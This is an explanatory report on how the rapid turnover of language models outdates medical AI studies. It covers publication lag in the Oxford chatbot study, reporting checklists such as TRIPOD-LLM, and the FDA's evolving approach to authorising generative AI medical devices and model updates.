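Testing the models without human participants would not have revealed these problems. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on licensing-exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the participants using it got the matching scenario right. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results on a given scenario did not help predict how often real people would name one.

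### Where the months went

| Stage of the Oxford study | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's release to the first participant | May to 21 August 2024 | About 3 |
| Data collection | 21 August to 14 October 2024 | 1.8 |
| End of data collection to submission | 14 October 2024 to 4 May 2025 | 6.6 |
| Peer review and revision | 4 May to 22 October 2025 | 5.6 |
| Acceptance to online publication | 22 October 2025 to 9 February 2026 | 3.6 |

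The whole process took about 21 months, and participants were needed for less than two of those months. Just over nine months passed after submission, which is unusually long. Gabashvili found usable dates for 545 journal articles that evaluated language models, in medicine and other fields. The newest model in each study had a median age of 299 days when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took a median of another 137 days. Of the articles published after their model's successor came out, 80.6% had also reached the journal after that date, so faster peer review would solve only part of the problem.

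The time before submission includes analysis, writing, any wait before the study began, and any rejections by other journals. Gabashvili could not separate these. The analysis found no clear sign that studies with human assessors took longer to reach submission, but the evidence is thin because the type of assessor was unknown for about 60% of the sample.

Many researchers also start with an older or cheaper model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in 12,668 papers from medicine, law and other fields with the best model available when the researchers ran their tests. On an index of general capability, the median paper's model scored 10.45 points lower, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers do not give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate it. In the 746 papers that gave one, the median gap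 was 3.52 points. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but it exists before writing and review begin.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also blame the choice of model for the long lag of randomised trials. They found that 62% of trials tested a model family that no longer received new releases, compared with 16% of preprints (papers posted online before peer review). Trials of families still in development lagged no more than other studies.

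That last result is weaker than it looks, because it comes from only 22 trials and the method dates each study by the newest release in the model family it names. A trial that tested the original GPT-4 and was published two years later would count as a study of a much newer GPT-4. Some trials of GPT-3.5 may also have begun when that model was current. Choosing a newer model would help, but the time a trial takes probably matters more than this analysis suggests.

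### Six recent studies compared

The table compares the Oxford study with five others. The first two, discussed earlier, are the observations of Note Buddy, Singapore General Hospital's AI scribe, and the Kenyan trial of AI Consult. The third, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer product on 60 written cases. The fourth compared general models with two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The fifth, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026), tested six models on 50 written cases. The figures in the last column are minimums because they exclude OpenAI's smaller and specialised releases.

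| Study | OpenAI model or product | Released | Data collected | Published | Gap in months | Newer OpenAI models by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, public using chatbots | GPT-4o | May 2024 | Aug to Oct 2024 | Feb 2026 | 21 | 5 |
| Singapore, AI scribe | GPT-4o | May 2024 | Until May 2025 | Mar 2026 | 22 | 6 |
| Kenya, decision support | GPT-4o | May 2024 | Apr to Jul 2025 | Mid-2026 | About 25 | 7 |
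| ChatGPT Health, written cases | ChatGPT Health | Jan 2026 | Jan to Feb 2026 | Feb 2026 | 1.5 | 0 |
| General models against clinical tools | GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | Autumn 2025 to Feb 2026 | Jun 2026 | 6 | 2 |
| Urology, written cases | GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 2026 | Jul to Oct 2026 | Oct 2026 | 3.5 | 2 |

The three slow studies observed people using a tool, while the three fast ones mainly tested models on written cases or benchmark questions. Six studies are too few to prove a pattern. The gap also depends on the starting date. The Kenyan paper names the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and counting from then would cut its gap to about 13 months.

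Larger samples fall between these extremes. The median gap was 14.2 months for the health-related papers in Gabashvili's collection. Gabashvili also cites a separate analysis by Kim and colleagues of 5,343 medical papers, which found the same median.

Even a short delay between testing and publication draws complaints. The physician Vinay Prasad called the comparison with clinical tools "already obsolete" on publication because its last tests were at least four months old. That is too harsh, because OpenAI had not announced a retirement date for GPT-5.2 by December 2026, and hospitals may still have products that run on it. Faster publication would not have settled the more serious dispute about the paper, which involves claims that take time to examine. JMIR, a medical publisher, reported that OpenEvidence had demanded a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and flawed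 methods.

### The dispute over the Oxford study

In February 2026, Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* used the Oxford study as its main example. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose had pointed out that participants used only three models, and ChatGPT had since moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. Llama 3 also had a successor, and few people used Command R+. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life". Julia Powles, a law professor, defended independent studies, arguing that the only other checks are inside the companies.

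Adam Mahdi, who led the research group, told Science News that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that people did not know what to tell the chatbot and could not sort its good advice from its bad. The paper concedes that its results are only a lower bound on what newer models could achieve, but adds that higher benchmark scores may not help real users.

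Each side is right about part of the study. The models alone identified conditions with 94.9% accuracy, so a more knowledgeable model could have added at most about five points. Nearly all the loss came in conversation with users. The models alone chose the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases, so a better model could have helped a good deal with that task.

How well a conversation goes also depends partly on the model. A chatbot that always asked whether a headache came on suddenly would get that detail from many people who had not thought to mention it. Newer models may be better at asking such questions, but exam scores don't measure this.

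The obvious way to settle the matter is to repeat the experiment with current models and new participants, but nobody seems to have published such a repeat by early December 2026. The nearest work tests newer models without members of the public. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) partly repeated the ChatGPT Health test, in which the product had underestimated about half of the emergencies. The study ran 17 of the test's scenarios on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, in two formats. One copied the original's exam style, with a forced choice of four letters and no clarifying questions. The other used messages like those a patient would write.

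They concluded that the exam format caused the failures. If so, artificial conditions can make a model look either worse or better than it is in use. Direct questions made the Oxford models look better. But the Oxford results are also a reason to distrust tests that replace real patients with messages researchers write in a patient's style.

A small randomised trial suggests that the user's knowledge matters. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with access to a model chose the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. The cases differed from Oxford's, so the results are only loosely comparable, but students probably know better than most patients which symptoms to report and which suggestions to reject.

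### Which findings outlast the model

Accuracy scores go out of date fastest, but an old study is better evidence that AI can do a task than that it cannot. If GPT-4o could recognise a condition from a written case, its successors probably can too, although they occasionally regress. A newer model may well succeed where GPT-4o failed.

Readers often miss which models a study tested because of how researchers word their conclusions. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their findings about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not learn that the researchers tested a small, cheap model with no access to search.

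Findings about people last longer. Patients do not learn which symptoms matter when a new model is released, so the incomplete first messages in the Oxford study will probably recur with any chatbot. The Kenyan clinicians' reluctance to act on alerts would probably persist too. But habits change as people gain experience, and even a control group can become outdated. Bean and colleagues note that few people saw AI-written summaries in search results in autumn 2024. A control group using a search engine today may read a language model's answer without having asked for one.

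Findings about test methods also tend to last. The Oxford study showed that exam scores and simulated patients can both fail to predict what happens with real users, so a developer who relies on either should now have to show that it does predict this. The result for simulated patients could become outdated, because GPT-4o played them and a newer model might play them more realistically. Showing that would require a comparison with real participants.

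### How researchers make a reporting checklist

Readers can make these judgements only if the paper reports which model the researchers tested, when and how. Reporting checklists are meant to ensure that papers include these details. Checklist developers usually collect candidate items from earlier guidelines and published studies, then put them to a panel of experts in a Delphi process. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the plan for a checklist called STARD-AI, describes the Delphi process as a staged series of surveys or interviews that aims at consensus. In a typical round, each expert rates an item such as "report the model's version", sees how the others voted and rates it again. Items with enough support stay in the checklist. For STARD-AI, a separate group then tried out the draft.

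Reporting checklists can take years to develop. In April 2019, a team announced TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for studies of tools that predict a diagnosis or the course of a disease. According to the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a public protocol followed in March 2021. The finished checklist appeared in April 2024. By then ChatGPT had been released, and the checklist needed an extension for language models almost immediately.

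That extension is TRIPOD-LLM. Its team used a faster Delphi process and posted a preprint, *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement*, in July 2024. The journal version, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025), came out six months later. It has 19 main items divided into 50 subitems, 32 of which apply to every study.

### What TRIPOD-LLM and CHART ask for

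These are the TRIPOD-LLM items that matter most when models change:

| What authors should report | Which studies |
|---|---|
| The model's name, version and last date of training | All |
| Prompts and settings, such as temperature and maximum length | Studies that develop or evaluate models, or work on methods |
| The date on which they ran a closed-source model | Evaluations, including those in healthcare settings |
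| Results after any update to the model | All, where it applies |
| Where to find the study protocol, and whether they registered the study | Evaluations in healthcare settings |
| Whether the data and code are available | All |

The list covers most of what a reader needs, but it has two gaps. It includes an item for the model's "version" but doesn't require the dated name that identifies one fixed model, so authors could write "GPT-4o" and consider the item complete. The item on settings doesn't apply to studies in the checklist's category for tools in clinical workflows unless authors also classify their work as an ordinary evaluation, even though these are the studies in which a changed setting could affect patients.

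CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, published in *BMJ Medicine* in 2025, covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. *From Divergent Guidelines to Delphi-Ready Items* used CHART in research on cancer guidelines to document the model's identifiers, the prompts, how the researchers asked their questions, the evaluation and the human oversight. A study like Oxford's could reasonably use both checklists.

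### Whether the living checklist has moved

Gallifant and colleagues call TRIPOD-LLM a living guideline. They plan to review new literature, take comments from researchers and issue updated versions regularly, which in principle avoids another five-year wait. Authors can fill in the current form on an interactive website.

There is little sign that TRIPOD-LLM has been revised. In July 2026, the EQUATOR Network's register of reporting guidelines still gave the original paper by Gallifant and colleagues as the reference for the guideline. The register may not reflect small changes to the guideline's website, but it would probably list a substantial new edition.

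The checklist is due for an update. Its examples of settings include the seed (a number that makes random choices repeatable), temperature, maximum length and penalties, but not whether a model reasons before answering, or for how long. The reasoning setting can change results considerably, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra no longer accepts a custom temperature. A careful author would report the reasoning setting anyway, since the list only gives examples, but Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on.

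They propose their own 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, to cover such details. Their claim that no existing checklist applies to a simple test of an off-the-shelf model overstates the need for a new one, because TRIPOD-LLM has a category for such studies. Adding a few items to TRIPOD-LLM would be simpler for authors than introducing another checklist.

### Whether authors comply

Reporting has improved since 2023 but still often lacks the most important details. Bin Tareaf and colleagues looked at medical papers that named a model in the title or abstract. The share that also gave a version, date, setting or similar detail there rose from 38.4% in 2023 to 73.5% in 2026. Among randomised trials, it was only 50%. The other half may give the version in their methods sections, so the study's conclusion that nobody can tell which model those trials tested goes too far.

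Stricter measures give lower figures. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) found a dated version or an equally precise identifier in seven of 40 records. In Gringras and Salahshoor's sample, 18.4% of full papers stated the date of testing. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney care and found that many left out details of the model and prompts, and few shared code. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* found similar problems in radiology studies.

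Many of the papers probably predate TRIPOD-LLM, so these results do not show that it has failed. Some authors do use it. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, published in April 2026, includes a completed checklist that shows where the paper covers each item. Journals could require a completed checklist from all authors and reject any manuscript that does not give the model's dated version, which an editor can check in a minute.

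Complete reporting would let readers see how old the evidence is, though it would not make any study more current. It would also let other researchers repeat the test, at least until the developer retires the model. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examines this risk.

### Faster ways to keep evidence current

Preprints are the quickest remedy. Bean's website dates the Oxford study to April 2025, so an early version was probably available ten months before the journal published it. In April 2025, GPT-4o was 11 months old and GPT-5 was four months from release. Across Gabashvili's collection, the newest model was a median of 218 days old in preprints and 504.5 days old in journal articles. Part of that difference arises before peer review begins, possibly because researchers who post preprints work faster or choose newer models.

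Preprints are not always current, though. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* found three, all posted on 15 July 2026, whose newest models were between 15 and 24 months old. Preprints also lack peer review, which matters more for a trial that could change patients' care than for an exam score. Gabashvili suggests releasing the model identifiers, test dates, protocol, code and outputs before formal review. Readers could then use the results with suitable caution in the meantime.

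Repeating an existing study on a new model should do more to improve the evidence. The Oxford team registered its design and analysis plan in advance and published its code, data and scenarios. Data collection took less than eight weeks, and each participant received £2.25. Testing one new model against a fresh control group, with 600 answers in each group, would take about 600 people and cost around £1,350 in participant payments. Even with platform fees, staff time and ethical approval, this is cheap for a randomised study. Motivation is more likely to be the main obstacle, since researchers usually get less credit for repeating a study than for doing a new one.

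Shared test code makes studies without participants even easier to repeat. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* ran the same 45 cases ten times on each of 16 ChatGPT models, for a total of 7,200 assessments. Because the cases stayed the same, differences between the models are easier to interpret than differences between separate studies. But published cases can end up in models' training data. The Oxford team wrote new scenarios partly to avoid this, but those scenarios are now online too, so a repeat should include some unpublished ones.

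Clinical trials are harder to repeat, so Bin Tareaf and colleagues propose treating the model as a replaceable part. Researchers would set out in the protocol when they may switch to a newer model and what checks it must pass first. The results for each version would be less certain. If a trial spread its patients evenly over three models, the margin of error for each would be about 1.7 times as wide as for the whole trial. Even the Kenyan trial, which tested only one model, was too small to show whether patients benefited. A trial of this kind could therefore provide little evidence about any single model, but it would test a service that is upgraded under fixed rules, which is closer to what clinics will use.

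Readers also need to be able to find the newer result. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* found that few records connected an original evaluation to a test of a successor model. Journals could attach repeat tests to published articles, as they already do with corrections, and put the model version and test date at the top. A doctor who looked up the Oxford study in 2027 would then see whether anyone had repeated it.

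## How the US device regulator handles changing models

In the United States, the FDA can keep a tool off the market if it is a medical device. A reporting checklist cannot, though it can show readers that the evidence for a tool is old. The FDA authorises the version of a product that its maker tested. It has a workable way of handling later changes that the maker plans in advance, but it is still consulting on how to handle changes made by the company whose model the product runs on.

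### How the FDA authorises a device

US law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as bandages, can go on sale without a review. For a Class II device, the maker usually files an application called a 510(k) to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. A maker with no suitable predicate can ask the FDA to create a new category of device through the De Novo route. Class III devices carry the highest risk and normally need clinical trials.

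UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, went through the FDA's 510(k) process. The agency's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* compares it with an older system called d-Nav. Both calculate the next dose from the patient's blood glucose readings and a clinician's instructions. UpDoc also lets patients report readings and symptoms by voice or chat. The company submitted usability studies and software documentation, but no clinical study. The FDA received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the app 85 days later, on 23 December.

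Under the clearance letter from the FDA (2025), the company needs a new 510(k) for a major change in the app's intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. It can make smaller changes without applying, as long as it reviews and documents them. In practice the company decides whether a change needs a new 510(k), but it breaks the law if it doesn't apply when it should.

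These rules were written for devices that stay the same until their makers decide to change them, as hip implants and most medical software do. Earlier AI devices fitted the rules too, because their makers froze the trained model before submitting it. As of November 2024, the FDA had not approved any device that keeps learning while in use, according to the Norwegian Directorate of Health.

The FDA has also relied on manufacturers to test a representative sample of what a device might do. It acknowledges that for generative AI, the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

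### What a change control plan allows

In a predetermined change control plan, a device maker describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test them and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of a diabetes app knows that it will want to add languages and support new glucose monitors, and a separate application for each would be slow and add little safety.

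The FDA cleared a plan for UpDoc together with the app. Its summary refers to six types of change but lists five:

| Type of change | Examples |
|---|---|
| Default values and definitions | The target range for blood glucose; the highest insulin dose a clinician can set |
| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins; dose ranges that follow clinical guidelines |
| Dosing features | Doses that depend on meals; sliding scales |
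| Interface | Spanish or Mandarin; new layouts and icons |
| Ways of entering data | A new glucose monitor; voice commands |

If UpDoc adds Spanish, the company runs automated tests on the updated software, which must pass every one. Clinical experts review the change, and if the risk warrants it, the company checks that Spanish-speaking patients can use the app safely. The dose calculation must not change. The company then tells users about the change in the app and on the clinicians' website, updates the instructions and files a record of the work.

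This plan works because UpDoc's dosing is deterministic, so the same readings under the same treatment plan always produce the same dose. Each test has one right answer, and software that passes a test once will pass it every time. This is not guaranteed with a language model. A model that correctly picks out the glucose reading from a patient's message 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without an error. If the software had to pass every test, this model would usually fail, while one with twice the error rate would still pass about one time in seven.

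### Whether UpDoc is a generative AI device

According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared what the company called the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models. In September, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none enabled by generative AI.

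*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, suggests how both could be true. In its reading, a language model talks to the patient and turns the answers into structured data, and fixed rules then calculate the dose within limits the clinician sets. The health department may count a device as generative only if generative AI performs the medical function the FDA reviewed. Press coverage in 2024 named GPT-4 and Google models among those UpDoc used, but the FDA's public documents identify no foundation model or version.

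The June announcement could also have concerned a later clearance than the one in December 2025. Innolitics could not rule this out, but a later clearance would make the health department's statement harder to explain. The FDA may have authorised a generative device since September, and new clearances can take weeks to appear in its public database.

Fixed dosing rules prevent a language model from inventing a dose, but the model can still supply the rules with wrong information. If a patient reports a reading of 115 and the model records 150, the rules will calculate the dose for 150, and the patient could take too much insulin.

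### When the model's developer makes the change

UpDoc's published plan allows the company to raise the maximum insulin dose, but it does not mention replacing a language model. If the app runs on a commercial model and the model's developer retires it, UpDoc has to decide whether the replacement could significantly affect safety. If it could, UpDoc needs a new 510(k). Otherwise, the company can document its reasons and switch.

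The app's first 510(k) took 85 days, but Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice before it retires a model. If a second 510(k) took as long, the app would have no authorised model for 25 days, even if the company had finished all its tests and applied on the day of the announcement. The three months' notice that OpenAI gave for GPT-4o would leave about a week for testing. OpenAI's usual six months would probably be enough.

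Changes under an unchanged name are harder still, because a device maker cannot assess a change that it does not know about.

A maker could try to cover future models by writing a plan that specifies the tests instead of the model, and promising to switch only to a model that passes them. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) identifies a tension, because these plans depend on describing changes in advance and generative systems may change in ways that nobody can fully describe. The tests may also need to change, since some old protocols will not run on newer models. Still, a plan built on tests is the most promising kind for these devices, since the maker would not have to rewrite it for every release.

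### How long the existing rules took

In 2019, the FDA began discussing AI devices that change. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the early steps listed in the table.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | The FDA publishes a discussion paper on AI devices that change |
| 2020 | It authorises the first change control plans |
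| January 2021 | It publishes an action plan |
| December 2022 | Congress gives the plans an explicit legal basis |
| April 2023 | The FDA publishes draft guidance on the plans for AI devices |
| December 2024 | It publishes the final guidance |

The final guidance came five years and eight months after the discussion paper. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that a new generation of models appears every six to nine months, so between seven and eleven generations would have appeared in that time. Some companies had a shorter wait, because those willing to negotiate individually could get a plan from 2020. Smaller companies with less regulatory expertise probably gained more from the written guidance.

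The FDA held its first advisory committee meeting on generative AI in November 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. In September 2025 it asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices* reports. It held a second committee meeting in November 2025 and published a discussion paper in August 2026. If the final guidance took as long after this paper as it did after the 2019 one, it would appear in April 2032. The FDA could well be faster this time, because change control plans now have a legal basis and several years of precedent.

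### The August 2026 discussion paper

The public had until 19 October to answer the 26 questions in the new paper. Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said in the announcement that patients and clinicians deserve an approach that "keeps pace with the rapid innovation of digital health technologies".

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not guidance, even in draft. According to the agency's web page for the paper, it proposes no policy change and sets no expectations for the evidence that companies submit. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

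The FDA starts with a grid that has two axes. The first is what the software does. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four categories: software can give information without directing anyone, direct the user to act, act under a clinician's supervision, or act on its own. A score for the risk of a future heart attack is non-directive, while a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care directs action. The second axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The examples below come from that account and from Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

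| What the software does | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain; how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Takes action | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The FDA would judge a product more by its likely behaviour than by its label. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a firm instruction less directive. The agency is considering assessing whole, realistic conversations, because a conversation can begin with general information and end with an instruction. It might rate the same output as riskier for a patient or a generalist than for a specialist, who may be better able to spot an error. Measurements can also be high-risk, even though they don't tell anyone what to do, because users often cannot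 check them. Both sending too many people to hospital and sending too few would count as harms.

The grid applies only to products that are already medical devices. A consumer chatbot could tell a patient how to adjust insulin, which is one of the FDA's high-risk examples, and still fall outside device law because of its intended use. Covington also notes that the FDA does not explain how positions on the grid relate to the three legal classes, or how much evidence each position would require.

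### Benchmarks and clinical confirmation

The FDA proposes to assess what it calls a device's competency, an idea partly inspired by proposals to license AI the way clinicians are licensed. The maker would first benchmark the device, then confirm the results in clinical conditions. Innolitics lists ten elements for benchmarking, and the maker would choose the ones relevant to its device.

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
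|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Timely escalation, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, without refusing proper requests |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | No false confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
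| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, and no rush to a diagnosis |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, units, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Language that suits the user, with empathy and no coercion |
| Generalisability | Reliability | Consistent results over repeated runs, rewording and long conversations |
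| Generalisability | Results across groups | Performance by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Agents only | Acting in several steps | Safe plans, detection of tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps |

Several of these elements address failures that studies have found. For example, a test of information gathering could show whether a chatbot asks about the kind of symptoms that participants in the Oxford study left out. The maker would test the finished product with its instructions, documents and safeguards, so a good score for the underlying model would not be enough.

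The people or models that judge the answers would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. OpenAI's HealthBench results, in which GPT-4.1 grades other OpenAI models, would probably not qualify for a device built on one of those models. Independent organisations could also keep test sets secret, which would reduce contamination.

The FDA lists five approaches to clinical confirmation, from tests on past patient data to prospective studies, but it would not require a prospective study for every device. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA is considering several standards of comparison, including a panel of qualified clinicians and the care that patients would receive without the device. The choice of standard matters because an app that performs worse than a specialist could still be an improvement for patients who would otherwise wait months to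 see one.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

In its most consequential proposal, the FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more closely once it is on sale. Monitoring could take three forms. The maker could rerun the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes to the model. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations. Software could check for drift, such as a fall in performance when a different group of patients starts using the device.

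In 2024, the consultancy Innolitics proposed to the FDA that companies trade premarket testing for monitoring after launch. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one population, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is paid by companies that would save money under this arrangement, but its argument is strong for generative AI in particular, because a developer may retire the model before a long study ends.

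Monitoring is less reassuring when errors are rare and serious. Suppose a device makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, patients have 5,000 conversations a month, and clinicians review a random 100 of them. On average, the reviewers will take ten months to see their first dangerous error, and by then the device will have made about 50. They would do better to review conversations with patients who later needed emergency care. A premarket study of 300 patients would probably miss the problem too, so testing before sale is not clearly better. But study volunteers have agreed to take part in research and have researchers watching over them, which is not true of most patients who use a device on sale.

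The FDA also suggests comparing a changed device's benchmark results with those from before authorisation. Because medical guidelines change too, the maker would need to run an updated test alongside the original one.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will accept the trade in practice. Earlier guidance let postmarket data fill some gaps in the evidence for other devices, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option.

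### Model updates and master files

The FDA asks in Question 24 of its request for public feedback how makers should handle updates by outside model developers. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the range of controls under consideration, from a record in the maker's own files to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Change control plans are one option in between.

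The device maker first has to find out that the model has changed. The FDA asks about contracts that require model developers to give notice of changes, and about technical controls. In 2024 Innolitics asked the agency whether rerunning a fixed test every night would be enough. A nightly test would catch a large change quickly, but it could miss a small one, and patients might already be using the new version when it ran.

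Device makers often know little about the models they buy, so the FDA suggests voluntary master files. A model's developer would send the agency confidential information about the model, and device makers could refer to the file in their applications without seeing it. The FDA already accepts such files for other components. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that the idea is similar to the way drug capsules are handled, where the capsule manufacturer may not want to tell the drug company the ingredients but can tell the regulator.

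A file could cover the model's design, training data sources, known failures, results for different patient groups, and the developer's commitments to give notice of updates. It would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe.

The notice commitments could be the most useful part, because they would give every device maker the same warning. But developers have little reason to take part. They already sell their models to health companies without a master file, and the FDA asks what would make a voluntary scheme useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose". They would also have to update the files often. At its recent pace of one numbered model about every nine weeks, OpenAI would have to write or amend a file nearly six times a year.

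### A worked example

Suppose a company sells an app for people who have recently left hospital after heart failure. Patients report their weight and symptoms, and the app tells them to carry on as usual, call the clinic or go to an emergency department. The app directs patients to act but takes no action itself. Its users often cannot tell when the advice is wrong, and a missed emergency could kill them. The app therefore belongs near the severe end of the consequences axis, and the FDA would expect strong evidence.

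The company benchmarks the app on 1,000 written cases, of which 400 are emergencies. It sets two limits in advance. The app must send at least 95% of the emergencies to hospital, and no more than 10% of the other cases. The app passes, does well in a shadow deployment, and goes on sale with the FDA's authorisation. A year later, the model's developer announces that it will retire the model in 60 days, and the company reruns the cases on the successor. These results are invented:

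| | Limit | Authorised version | New model | New model with revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to hospital | At least 95% | 392 of 400 (98%) | 396 of 400 (99%) | 386 of 400 (96.5%) |
| Other cases sent to hospital | At most 10% | 36 of 600 (6%) | 96 of 600 (16%) | 42 of 600 (7%) |

The new model recognises more emergencies but sends far too many other people to hospital, so the app fails. The company revises the instructions so that the app sends fewer people to hospital. The app passes again, but it now misses 14 emergencies, up from 8.

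Whether that is acceptable depends on how the company wrote its limits. The revised app scored 96.5% on 400 cases, so its true rate could be as low as about 94%. It passes if the limit applies to the score, but fails if the limit applies to the lower end of the margin of error. The authorised version would still pass in the second case, because the lower end of its margin is about 96%.

A company with a change control plan that covers new models and applies the limit to the score could switch within the 60 days. Without a plan, it would have to judge whether six more missed emergencies in 400 significantly affect safety. A cautious company would decide they might and apply for a new authorisation. If the FDA took as long as it did with UpDoc, the old model would shut down before the agency reached a decision.

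### What commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and model developers, supports a grid with two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on it, because otherwise two companies could rate similar products differently. It also worries that sudden jumps in requirements between parts of the grid would encourage companies to design around the boundaries instead of reducing risk. It does not want the FDA to treat a product as riskier just because patients use it, and it opposes using the grid as an unofficial classification system.

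Device makers have generally preferred to keep the existing rules. In January 2025, their trade group AdvaMed argued that the FDA already had enough power to regulate generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). In an earlier consultation on monitoring, AdvaMed opposed new universal requirements and called for a risk-based approach, according to MedTech Dive. That position could conflict with the proposed trade, because if the FDA asks for less evidence before sale, only monitoring can make up the difference.

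The AMA also favours risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that other provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance.

Some patient advocates are more concerned about products the paper does not cover. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. Under current law the FDA could do little about most of them.

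The framework as a whole faces two objections, the first of which is legal. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit the FDA's existing processes, but that those for monitoring may need new powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products, and a device with a doctor's competencies blurs that division. The second objection comes from the Chamber, which dislikes the word "competency" because it could suggest a general, human-like ability, and would prefer tests of specific tasks.

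The other objection is that the FDA does not explain what counts as a pass. Makers normally derive their acceptance criteria from a detailed description of what the device should do. Lenz notes that the paper does not discuss how to write such a description for a device whose outputs vary, and argues that the FDA should have settled this before turning to risk and testing. The objection is strong because, in the heart failure example, whether the update is safe and legal depends on how the company defined a pass.

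### Devices in use before authorisation

While the FDA consults, many companies are avoiding its rules. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by handling administrative work. In 2024 Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users wellness advice, and said the feature did not need an FDA application. One drawback of the delay is that it gives companies a reason to build products that nobody has to review.

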